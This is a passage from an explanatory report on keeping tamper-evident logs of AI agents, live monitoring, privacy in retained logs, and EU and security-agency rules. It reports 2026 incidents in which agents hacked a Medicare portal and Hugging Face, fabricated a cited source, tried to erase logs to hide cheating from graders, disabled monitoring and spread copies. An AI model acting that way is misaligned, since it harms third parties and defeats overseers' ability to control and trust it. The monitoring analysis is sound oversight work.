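Bindschaedler and colleagues put their copies on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. They project that 100,000 log entries in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. They consider this worthwhile when two organisations are in dispute and have not agreed on a neutral party to hold the evidence. For internal audits, they think a hash chain in write-once storage is enough. The manufacturer could also email the latest fingerprint to its auditor.

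### Proving one entry among a million

With a plain hash chain, an auditor may have to recompute a long stretch of the log to check one payment. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. The logging program pairs the entries' fingerprints and computes a new fingerprint from each pair, then repeats the process with the new fingerprints until only one, the root, remains.

Because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a tree for a million entries has 20 levels. To prove that the log contained the Hartley payment, the manufacturer gives the auditor that entry and 20 fingerprints, one from each level. The auditor combines them in order and checks that the result matches the root she already holds. At 32 bytes each, the fingerprints total 640 bytes, and the auditor does not need to see any of the other 999,999 entries.

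### What an unchanged log does not prove

A valid chain shows that nobody changed an entry after the outside copy of its fingerprint was made, but not that the entry was true. If the harness wrongly recorded that the finance manager had approved the payment, the chain would preserve the error. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that approvers digitally sign each specific action they approve. The harness could not produce the finance manager's signature without her key. An attacker who takes over the computer that writes the log can still add false entries from then on, because the chain protects only earlier entries.

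The log may also be incomplete. If the logging program covers only the agent's payment tool and the agent finds another program that can send money, a payment made through that program would leave no entry and no gap in the log's numbering. The best check is to compare the log with records that someone else keeps. If the bank statement lists fifteen payments and the log lists fourteen, the log is missing one. The six agencies recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports and system logs against each other. Such comparisons are harder for actions such as reading a contract, which leave no outside record unless the contract store keeps its own log.

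### Keeping agents away from the logs

In the six agencies' scenario, the update agent could delete the firewall logs at an insider's request because the company had given it broad write access to the file system. If the logs had formed a hash chain with fingerprints stored elsewhere, an investigator could have detected the deletion but not recovered the deleted entries.

The agencies advise companies to isolate agents in environments with no write access to logs, and to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed and approved it. The harness or a separate service can write the log entries instead. Whichever does should send them to another computer, since an agent that can run any command may be able to edit files on its own machine. If the company had kept the update agent's activity log this way, it would still have had a record of the insider's request and the deletion.

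An agent may also interfere with monitoring without being asked. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California's complaint cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

### How much logging costs

Logging takes very little time. In simulated runs of 10,000 actions, Bindschaedler and colleagues found that a plain log took a median of 20 microseconds and 272 bytes per action, while their full system took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. About one action in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because it completed a batch, which the system then had to sign. For an agent that takes six seconds per action, that delay is half a percent of the action's time. On 38 actions from real coding agents, the full system took about 14 microseconds longer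 per action than a plain log.

Inspecting an action's content takes longer than recording it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for scanning before an action runs, and some checks need another call to a model. In the paper's storage example, a run of 1,000 recorded steps at 512 bytes each would produce about half a megabyte. A million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte daily.

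Those figures exclude the documents, which the log stores separately and refers to by their fingerprints. An agent that resends its history might transmit 210,000 words to collect 20,000, as in the earlier example of 20 passes. At six bytes per word, saving every request in full would take 1.26 megabytes. Saving each document once would take 120 kilobytes, and the 20 log entries would add 10 kilobytes. Any of these amounts is trivial for a company paying £40,000 invoices, so the technical demands of logging are a poor reason to leave an agent's actions unrecorded.

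Bindschaedler and colleagues did not measure what share of an agent's actions reaches the log, and they state that completeness is not a goal of their design. As future work, they suggest running the program that carries out tool calls inside a hardware enclave, as AEGIS does for a router, so that outsiders could check which code was running. This would make the log harder to bypass, but an agent with another route to the outside world could still bypass it.

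### What a thief could find

The documents behind the Hartley entries include an invoice, a contract and two companies' bank details. After a year, the log might hold every contract the agent had opened, including some the company had since deleted elsewhere. The six agencies warn that agentic systems already attract attackers because they combine prompts, company data and access keys. A full log adds past data to the data the agent is currently handling. If the company keeps the log on its gateway, someone who breaks in can read old traffic as well as intercept new messages.

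The log does not need to contain working access keys. It can identify the credential an agent used without storing the secret part.

### Logs as evidence in court

A court can order a company to keep logs that it would otherwise delete. On 13 May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to do this in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other plaintiffs. The order covered output logs that users had asked OpenAI to delete or had a legal right to erase, according to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. The judge thought it was too early to decide whether the demand was proportionate, and within days she refused to narrow the order.

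OpenAI normally removes deleted chats and API content within 30 days. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order affected ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu. It also did not affect API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI had never stored their prompts or answers.

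The duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the court approved two weeks later. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, apart from those originating in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep preserving data from accounts listed in the agreement. OpenAI said only a small legal and security team could access the stored data.

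In the same case, the plaintiffs also asked for 120 million logs of users' conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. It later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. The magistrate judge ordered it to produce all 20 million, and a district judge upheld this on 5 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the courts considered users' privacy sufficiently protected because the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, the logs were de-identified, and an existing order restricted their use.

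The news organisations later asked the court to sanction OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI denied violating the preservation order, according to Moreno's (2026) *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*.

Courts can also make conversations public. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports a ruling in lawsuits over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which a ChatGPT user killed eight people and then herself. On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California ordered most of the user's ChatGPT conversations into the public court record. The judge rejected OpenAI's arguments about privacy and the police investigation, and let the company withhold only practical instructions for making weapons and one name.

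The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI should have alerted the police when it closed the user's account in 2025, so the conversations are evidence about the company's conduct as well as the user's. Few cases are this extreme, but others may use any company's full logs as evidence against it, which gives companies a reason to keep less. If Hartley Services sued over its unpaid invoice, for example, it might demand a log that also contained the manufacturer's contracts with Hartley's competitors.

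### Surveillance of users and staff

Companies and governments can also use logs to watch people. Chan and colleagues worry that this could extend to people who run their own agents on rented computers. They consider having cloud companies look for large deployments and ask the customers running them to prove that they keep suitable records. But a few companies dominate the cloud market, so monitoring their customers could amount to monitoring much of society. Poor security at those companies could also let attackers obtain sensitive information.

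Chan and colleagues see a similar danger if useful services accept only agents from certified companies, because users would then have to put up with whatever logging those companies chose, even if it was excessive. To reduce these risks, they suggest starting with voluntary standards and giving priority to business uses and dangerous tools, such as platforms that handle pathogens. They warn of possible abuse but do not estimate how likely it is. The New York case confirms, however, that one company can hold tens of billions of conversations.

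Users may not know who reads their logs. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

Employees have less choice than customers about which agents they use. The invoice agent's log could show when the finance manager signs in, what she asks for and how long she spends on each approval. An auditor needs those times to judge whether she read what she approved, but her employer could also use them to rank or discipline staff. If she knows this, she might leave each request open for a minute without reading it, which would make the log less reliable evidence of what she read.

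### Redaction

Redaction removes sensitive details from the log. Removing access keys hardly affects an investigation, but removing account numbers would hide the Hartley error. The company could instead replace each account number with its own fixed code. The investigator could then see that the money went to the first of the two accounts without learning its number.

The code has to depend on a secret key. Without one, a fingerprint of an eight-digit account number offers little protection, because a computer can quickly compute the fingerprints of all 100 million possible numbers and find the match.

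Emails and conversations are harder to redact because they can identify someone without naming them. National Law Review advises organisations to treat de-identification as a way to reduce risk, not as a guarantee. De-identification was one of the safeguards the courts relied on when they ordered that the 20 million ChatGPT conversations be given to the plaintiffs.

### Short retention

Deleting logs early protects their contents from thieves and courts, as long as the company deletes them before it has a legal duty to preserve them. The zero-retention customers in the New York case had the strongest protection. Other arrangements keep data briefly. Chan and colleagues, writing in 2024, mention a Google "no-logging" provision under which the company kept logs for 72 hours.

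But a 72-hour log would be no help if Hartley Services first complained a month after the payment. Chan and colleagues point out that some harms appear so late that investigators may need an agent's logs long after it has stopped running. The manufacturer could keep one full log itself and ask its model provider to store nothing. This would leave fewer copies to steal, but it would also prevent the provider from using an account's history to uncover misuse, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002.

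As a compromise, *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents of old entries after a set period, but keeps the entries themselves and records the erasure. The hash chain remains valid because its fingerprints depend on digests of the contents, and the system keeps those digests. An auditor could still confirm that the invoice agent had permission to make the payment, but could no longer see that the register had returned two companies. Nian and colleagues' result about missing fields applies here too, because nobody can check a rule that depends on the erased contents.

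### Encryption and controlled access

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents of each entry with a separate key. An auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand receives three keys, which open only those entries. Someone who steals the log without any keys can still see metadata such as tool names and call times, but not contents such as invoices or contracts.

The separate keys all derive from one key for each batch of entries. If a court orders the company to hand over a batch key, the recipient can read the whole batch. The design limits what a company reveals in an audit it cooperates with, but not what a court can compel it to reveal. Deriving the keys this way also makes deletion harder, because anyone with the batch key can recreate any entry's key. To erase an entry permanently, the company has to destroy or replace the batch key.

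Someone also has to decide who receives keys. Chan and colleagues propose limiting how detailed the records are and how many a person can see. For instance, an investigator might be allowed to run only approved searches. They also suggest exploring data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide how others may use the data. The finance manager's employer might then need a staff representative's agreement before examining her approval times.

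### Aggregate analysis

Chan and colleagues mention differential privacy for regulators who need only totals. This method adds a controlled amount of random noise so that the published result depends very little on any one record. However, totals cannot explain a single payment, and the company calculates them from a detailed log that can still be stolen or obtained by court order.

For the invoice agent, the company could combine several of these measures. Its auditor could hold the fingerprints. The company could keep the payment entries for as long as it keeps its accounts, but erase the emails and contracts in the log after a year unless a law or court order required it to keep them longer. A year would be long enough to investigate Hartley's complaint. If a fraud was discovered after three years, the company could still show which account the agent had paid and under whose authority,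 but it might no longer have the forged invoice that led the agent to pay.

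## How soon is unauthorised action noticed, and can live monitoring speed this up?

An activity log only helps once someone has a reason to read it. In the Hartley case, that might have taken a month. In 2026, several agents exceeded their authority in far more serious ways, and some of those incidents went unnoticed for months even though records of them existed.

### How long the 2026 incidents took to surface

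In June 2026, OpenAI researchers asked an internal agent to look into public spending on medicine. The agent requested information from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website that publishes figures from the country's public health insurance programme. When the site refused some of it, the agent broke in and retrieved non-public files. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the government called the impact "relatively minor", and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

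The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident concludes that they were trying to cheat by finding the answers.

In a third, much less serious case, OpenAI asked a model for a list of large lakes with a web source, and the model uploaded its own file to the internet to cite as the source. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the date OpenAI discovered this, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates what appears to be the same event to October 2025.

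| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | Uploaded file |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents acted | 18 June | 11–13 July | October 2025 |
| Someone noticed | 11 August (OpenAI) | By 13 July (Hugging Face) | 25 May 2026 (OpenAI) |
| Someone traced it to OpenAI's agents | 11 August | 20 July | 25 May 2026 |
| The affected organisation learned of OpenAI's role | 10 September | 20 July | No break-in |
| The public learned of OpenAI's role | 24 September | 21 July | 16 September |

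The Medicare delay had two parts. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach, going by the date in TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, and another 30 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Together these make up the widely reported 84 days. (It was already 19 June in Australia when the agent broke in, so the gap is 83 days if both dates are Australian.)

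OpenAI's warning then went unread for almost 36 hours, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which describes emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. OpenAI had sent the warning to an address meant for security tips from the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the inbox was checked only once a day and attracted hoaxes. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the break-in. Until then, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

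Developers do not always report the incidents they know about. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in spring 2026, and company officials knew but chose not to disclose it, according to Reuters reporting cited in Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI later said the episode was not a security incident. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months after they happened. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed misconfigured evaluations that went back to April.

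Several of these incidents happened during tests or internal research, without the safeguards that customers' agents normally have. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI found that giving the agents the instructions and harness of its Codex product could cut their tendency to attack systems outside the test to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI designed these experiments itself, with the breach in mind. The result also gives little reassurance about the Medicare case, because that agent was doing ordinary research and nobody had asked it to hack anything.

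### Which records made reconstruction possible

Hugging Face could work out what had happened but not who was responsible. It rebuilt a timeline of about 17,600 logged events with the help of GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own hardware. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it chose this approach because the guardrails on other providers' models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Running the model locally also kept the logs, which contained stolen credentials, inside the company. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that Hugging Face still did not know which model was behind the attack. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

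OpenAI had detailed records of its agents' work but did not realise that they had attacked Hugging Face. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems led its staff to files containing Hugging Face credentials, which the agents had stored in an outside account. When OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

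OpenAI and Hugging Face therefore had to compare records to solve the case. The matching details were indicators of compromise, the kind of evidence that critics found missing from Anthropic's report on GTG-1002. If the companies had compared such details on 17 July, they might have found the connection sooner, but OpenAI did not yet have a reason to suspect its own agents.

OpenAI found that the models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automatic graders. None of the observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool calls affected the logs that graders and monitors saw.

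In the Medicare case, OpenAI found the breach by searching the records of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government had not noticed the breach, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why. Services Australia staff later used the agency's logs to check whether the agent had done anything that OpenAI's email left out.

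A website's log can make an agent's behaviour look more innocent than it was. In September, Australia's deputy prime minister described the agent's contact with three other websites, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's, as "entirely normal". Information Age later reported that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before it turned to the Medicare portal. Both accounts may be true, because a refused request can look routine in a log until it is read alongside the agent's record of what it was trying to do.

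### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before its agents reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through an internal server and agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

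On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server, which had failed under their heavy use. OpenAI took the server offline, replaced it and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day and entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, two weeks after the June alert.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not realise at the time how important the agents' messages were. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but a faster alert is useful only if the people who receive it are prepared to stop the work. The June alert gave the team two weeks, and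 the agents kept running.

### How live monitoring works

A live monitor checks an agent's actions while the agent is still working. It may be an ordinary program, another model or both. For the invoice agent, it could work like this:

1. **Observe.** The harness sends the monitor each tool call, together with the earlier calls and their results.
2. **Compare.** The monitor checks this history against the agent's permitted scope: the finance manager's instruction, the spending limit, and the files and accounts the agent may use.
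3. **Score.** It estimates how likely it is that the agent is exceeding its authority, and how much harm this could do.
4. **Act.** With a low score, the agent continues. With a higher one, the monitor pauses it and asks the manager. With the highest, it stops the agent and alerts the security team.

The history matters because a series of acceptable steps can have an unacceptable result. Suppose the contract store denies the invoice agent access to a document. The agent then searches a shared mailbox, finds an old copy attached to a colleague's email and uses it to justify a payment. The agent may be allowed to search that mailbox and to make payments, so a monitor that checked each call separately might approve them all, while one with the full history could detect that the agent was getting around a refusal.

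OpenAI built a live monitor after a model trained for long tasks repeatedly worked around restrictions during internal use. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the monitor reviews the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user. The user then inspects the work and can let it continue if the alarm was false.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. One of these was a command to end every process the model could end on a machine, which did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI gave no error rates, and a replay is an imperfect test because the model may not misbehave in the same way twice.

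OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it discovered its agents' role in the Hugging Face breach. It had seen no serious circumvention since restoring limited access to the model several weeks earlier, but the cybersecurity tests took place in a different part of the company. OpenAI acknowledges that it mainly monitored agents' reasoning in internal coding rather than research workloads, and now aims to monitor every workload that gives a model access to tools. Monitors that rely on the chain of thought may also become less effective as models write down less of their reasoning.

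### Why rare events produce so many false alarms

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and 10 of them are harmful. A monitor catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The number of alerts each day is

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,010.

Only about 10 of these 10,000 daily alerts, or one in a thousand, are real. Checking each alert for 30 seconds would take 83 hours a day, which is more than ten full-time jobs. The people checking them would also probably stop paying attention, as the testers in Anthropic's approval experiment did after far fewer requests.

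A better catch rate would hardly change this, since even a monitor that caught all 10 harmful actions would still raise 10,000 false alarms. The company has to reduce the false alarms, either by checking each alert again or by monitoring fewer actions. The table compares some options. Where an option includes a second monitor, that monitor has the same catch rate as the first and sees only the actions the first flagged. High-impact actions make up 0.8% of the total, which is the share of tool calls that Anthropic classed as irreversible.

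| What the company monitors | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, with one monitor | 10,010 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Every action, with a second monitor that makes independent errors | 110 | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| Every action, with a second monitor that repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 5,010 | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| High-impact actions only, if they include all 10 harmful ones | 90 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
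| High-impact actions only, if they include 6 of the harmful ones | 86 | 5.9 | 4.1 |

An independent second check cuts the alerts by 99% and misses only one more harmful action every ten days. But two language models given the same history may well make the same mistakes, which would make the second check much less useful. A different kind of check, such as a program that compares an account number with the contract, is more likely to make different mistakes.

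Monitoring only high-impact actions works about as well if the company has identified them correctly. If it has not, the monitor never examines some harmful actions. For example, reading a file would probably not count as high-impact, although reading files was much of what the agent did wrong on the Medicare portal. The company could combine both methods by using two independent monitors on the high-impact actions. If those included all the harmful actions, there would be about 11 alerts a day, and more than nine in ten would be real.

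A false-alarm rate of 1% may be too pessimistic. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI ran a monitor on its internal coding agents for five months, covering tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many from staff testing the system, and none reached the highest severity. Even if every moderate alert had been false, the false-alarm rate would be at most about one in 10,000 sessions, and each session can contain many actions.

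The number of alerts does not measure how many harmful actions the monitor missed. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported, along with others they had not. This is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, and the monitor would need to catch at least as much as they do to be worth running.

### How much delay monitoring adds

Reviewing an agent's actions after a session need not slow the agent down, but it is too late to stop a payment made during the session. OpenAI's coding monitor reviewed sessions after they ended, although the company hoped a faster version could eventually check actions before they ran.

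We can use the earlier example of a 10-minute task with 100 actions to estimate the delay that checking in advance might cause. Each monitor takes 2 seconds per check, and a person takes 10 minutes to respond to an alert. With the error rates above, almost all alerts are false.

| What is checked before it runs | Time for monitors | Average wait for people | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | None | 10 minutes |
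| Every action, one monitor | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 10 minutes | 23 minutes 20 seconds |
| Every action, with an independent second monitor | 3 minutes 22 seconds | 6 seconds | 13 minutes 28 seconds |
| High-impact actions only, one monitor | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 minutes 7 seconds |

Most of the delay in the second row comes from people. One false alarm in a hundred actions interrupts each task once on average. The second monitor adds about 2 seconds and saves nearly 10 minutes. Checking only high-impact actions is faster still, and the company can review the remaining actions later.

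Running the monitors also costs money. In an interview quoted by thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems, but he did not say how much. If a monitor reread the agent's full history before each action, its traffic would grow as the agent loop's does, making long tasks the most expensive to monitor.

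### Who may stop an agent

In June, OpenAI's on-call staff could see that agents were misusing an internal server but let them continue. The company now expects staff to pause worrying activity if, 30 minutes after being notified, they cannot conclusively establish that the alert is false. It aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting the activity, and the most serious alerts go to someone on duty at any hour. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds.

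This is a sensible default, because wrongly pausing a test usually does much less harm than wrongly letting a break-in continue. But an agent can still do a lot in an hour. According to Dubach's summary of the company's timeline, the Hugging Face case involved 17,613 recorded actions over five days, or about 150 an hour. The invoice agent could make all of its morning's payments in 20 minutes.

For a payment, then, the monitor itself must be able to pause the agent, and people can decide afterwards whether to resume. OpenAI's monitor for long tasks leaves that decision to the user. This works for false alarms and honest mistakes, but a dishonest manager using the invoice agent to pay his own company would tell it to continue. The manufacturer could let any employee pause the agent but require someone outside the accounts department to restart it after a serious alert.

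Stopping one program may not stop everything it has started. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July. A company that wants to stop an agent quickly therefore needs a current list of the agent's copies and sub-agents. It should also cancel their credentials, so that an overlooked copy cannot keep using the bank or the supplier register.

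### Half-finished work and payments already sent

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause new problems. Suppose the monitor pauses the invoice agent after it has paid eight of fourteen suppliers. If someone restarts it from the beginning, it may pay those eight again, but if nobody restarts it, the other six go unpaid.

Programmers can prevent double payments by giving each payment a fixed reference number and having the payment system refuse any number it has already processed. The log can then show which payments went through, unless the pause came after the agent sent an order but before the bank replied. In that case, someone has to check with the bank.

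Other actions have effects that spread before anyone can reverse them. OpenAI's long-task model was told to post the results of a programming contest entry only on the company's internal chat, but it also published them on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the public entry, but acknowledges that other contestants had already seen it and that six later record-setting entries, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, credited its method. Nobody was harmed, but a trade secret could spread the same way.

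Hugging Face replaced its stolen credentials, which made the old ones useless, and rebuilt the affected machines, but it could not undo the copying of its private code. Stopping an agent early therefore does more to protect data than repairs made afterwards.

Money can sometimes be recovered. Once the bank had sent the £40,000, stopping the invoice agent would not bring it back. The manufacturer would have to ask the bank to try to recover the payment or persuade the recipient to return it, and a thief may already have moved the money on.

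The manufacturer could make such a payment reversible for a while by holding it before release. A two-hour hold on payments to new or changed accounts would exceed the hour OpenAI allows for an alert and a decision, and suppliers who expect to wait weeks for their money would hardly notice it. A programmer whose agent runs hundreds of commands an hour could not tolerate the same delay. In the Hartley Services case, the hold would have helped only if the monitor or a person had noticed within those two hours that the register had returned two companies.

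## What do governments require, and what do developers disclose?

The manufacturer could keep a complete log, monitor its agent and hold payments to new accounts, but few laws require any of this. As of late 2026, the most detailed binding rules on logs and oversight are in the European Union's AI Act, and most of them do not apply yet. Other governments have mainly published advice, while the UK's financial regulator applies older rules that were not written for agents.

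### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Annex I covers AI built into products that must already meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery.

The Act distinguishes between a provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer, which uses the system in its work. If a software company sold the invoice agent to the manufacturer, the software company would be the provider and the manufacturer the deployer. If the manufacturer built the agent itself, it would be both.

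| Article | Who it binds | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | Make the system able to record events automatically |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
| 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Keep the logs for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents |
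| 50 | Providers of any system that interacts directly with people | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system be able to log events throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace how it functioned. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but the article lists specific fields only for certain biometric systems. A provider of any other system might log that a sub-agent searched a supplier register but omit the reply, which would explain the Hartley error. An authority could object that the reply was relevant to identifying a risk, but probably only after an investigation had failed without it.

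The EU AI Act's *Article 19* requires providers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months unless other laws, especially on data protection, set a different period. The appliedAI Institute's *record keeping* guide describes a similar rule for deployers. Six months would cover Hartley's complaint, but not a fraud discovered years later. Companies only have to keep logs under their control, so the manufacturer would not have to obtain the records of its router or the supplier register.

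Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that took effect six days earlier, postponed them. The duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for Annex I systems on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates cover sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. These sections include Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26, which therefore do not apply yet. Article 50 is in a different chapter, and its duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI already applies.

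### Whether the invoice agent is high-risk

The Act would not normally cover an agent that a British company used only in Britain. Even if the manufacturer ran the agent at a factory in Ireland, it would probably not be high-risk, because Annex III does not include paying suppliers. The annex's entry on credit concerns the creditworthiness of people, not whether a company's invoice matches a contract.

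If the manufacturer instead used an AI system to rate the finance manager's performance from her approval times, that system would probably fall under the entry on employment. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*. These may settle some borderline cases.

An agent that can send £40,000 to a stranger would therefore have lighter logging duties than a program that only ranks job applicants. The high-risk rules mainly protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and a company can lose a lot of money without affecting any of these. Ordinary accounting rules would still require the manufacturer to keep records of its payments, but not the sub-agent's messages or the register's replies.

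If the agent wrote to suppliers, Article 50 would require the agent's provider to make sure that the suppliers' staff knew they were corresponding with an AI. It would not require the provider to tell them whose instructions the agent was following or whether the agent could agree to a new price.

### Oversight of systems that act

In *The Interposition Problem* (2026), a post on a European Commission discussion site, Stefano Valente argues that Article 14 suits systems that give advice, where a person reads a recommendation before deciding what to do. An agent acts first, and a person reviews the result later or not at all. Valente concludes that legislators need to redesign the oversight rules, because extending the existing ones would not be enough.

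Valente is most concerned about approvals that are formally valid but not freely given. An agent might ask for permission near the end of a long task, when refusing would waste hours of work. The log would show that the user agreed, although the agent had in effect made the decision. He proposes testing for this before a product goes on sale, by measuring how quickly people approve requests and whether they refuse more often when the stakes are higher. A finance manager who approved all 300 payments in two seconds each would fail both tests.

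The Act's wording supports the reply to Valente that its duties describe a result and leave the method open. Its definition of an AI system covers varying levels of autonomy and includes both recommendations and decisions that affect physical or virtual environments. Article 14 requires effective oversight suited to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to override or reverse the system's output, stop the system safely, and stay aware that they may trust it too much. If Article 14 covered the invoice agent, a review after payment would not meet this standard, because the money might already be gone. The provider would have to build in a delay or require approval before payment.

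This is a good answer to the claim that the article cannot apply to agents. But it leaves open what counts as effective, and Article 14 sets no minimum time for considering an approval. Until a court or technical standard settles the question, a company could claim that two-second approvals were enough. Measurements like Valente's would make that claim harder to defend.

Valente's other proposals are less convincing. He would prohibit agents from taking certain actions on their own even if the user consents, including irrevocable payments above a limit that the user sets. A company that wanted to avoid delays could set the limit at £1 million. In a reply to a reader, he also proposes that a person approve every sub-agent before it starts. For an agent that starts dozens of them, this would produce the flood of routine approvals that he identifies as a failure of oversight.

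The problem may also be less widespread than his argument implies. In October 2026, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, published a survey of AI use. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Older oversight rules fit that arrangement reasonably well. However, the results describe only the firms that took part, and pilots of payments made by agents were already under way.

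### Advice from six security agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, is more cautious than the AI Act but not legally binding. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering other solutions first, including dropping tasks of little value.

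They recommend introducing agents gradually. An organisation would start with clearly defined tasks and restricted access, give the agent more autonomy if ongoing evaluations supported it, and take it away after failures. The invoice agent might spend its first months matching old invoices to contracts, then begin preparing payments for the finance manager to release. On a strict reading of the low-risk rule, the agent would never release payments itself.

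The agencies want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. They give reasons to distrust current evaluations, including that results can change with small differences in wording, tests only partly reproduce real conditions, and agents may behave differently during tests. If the manufacturer cannot measure how likely its agent is to fail, it cannot calculate whether the time saved is worth the risk, but it can still limit how much money a failure would cost.

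The low-risk rule is hard to reconcile with how organisations already use agents. The agencies themselves observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Much of their advice concerns controls on high-impact actions, which an organisation that followed the rule would not delegate to agents. These controls are probably most useful to organisations that give agents riskier work than the agencies recommend.

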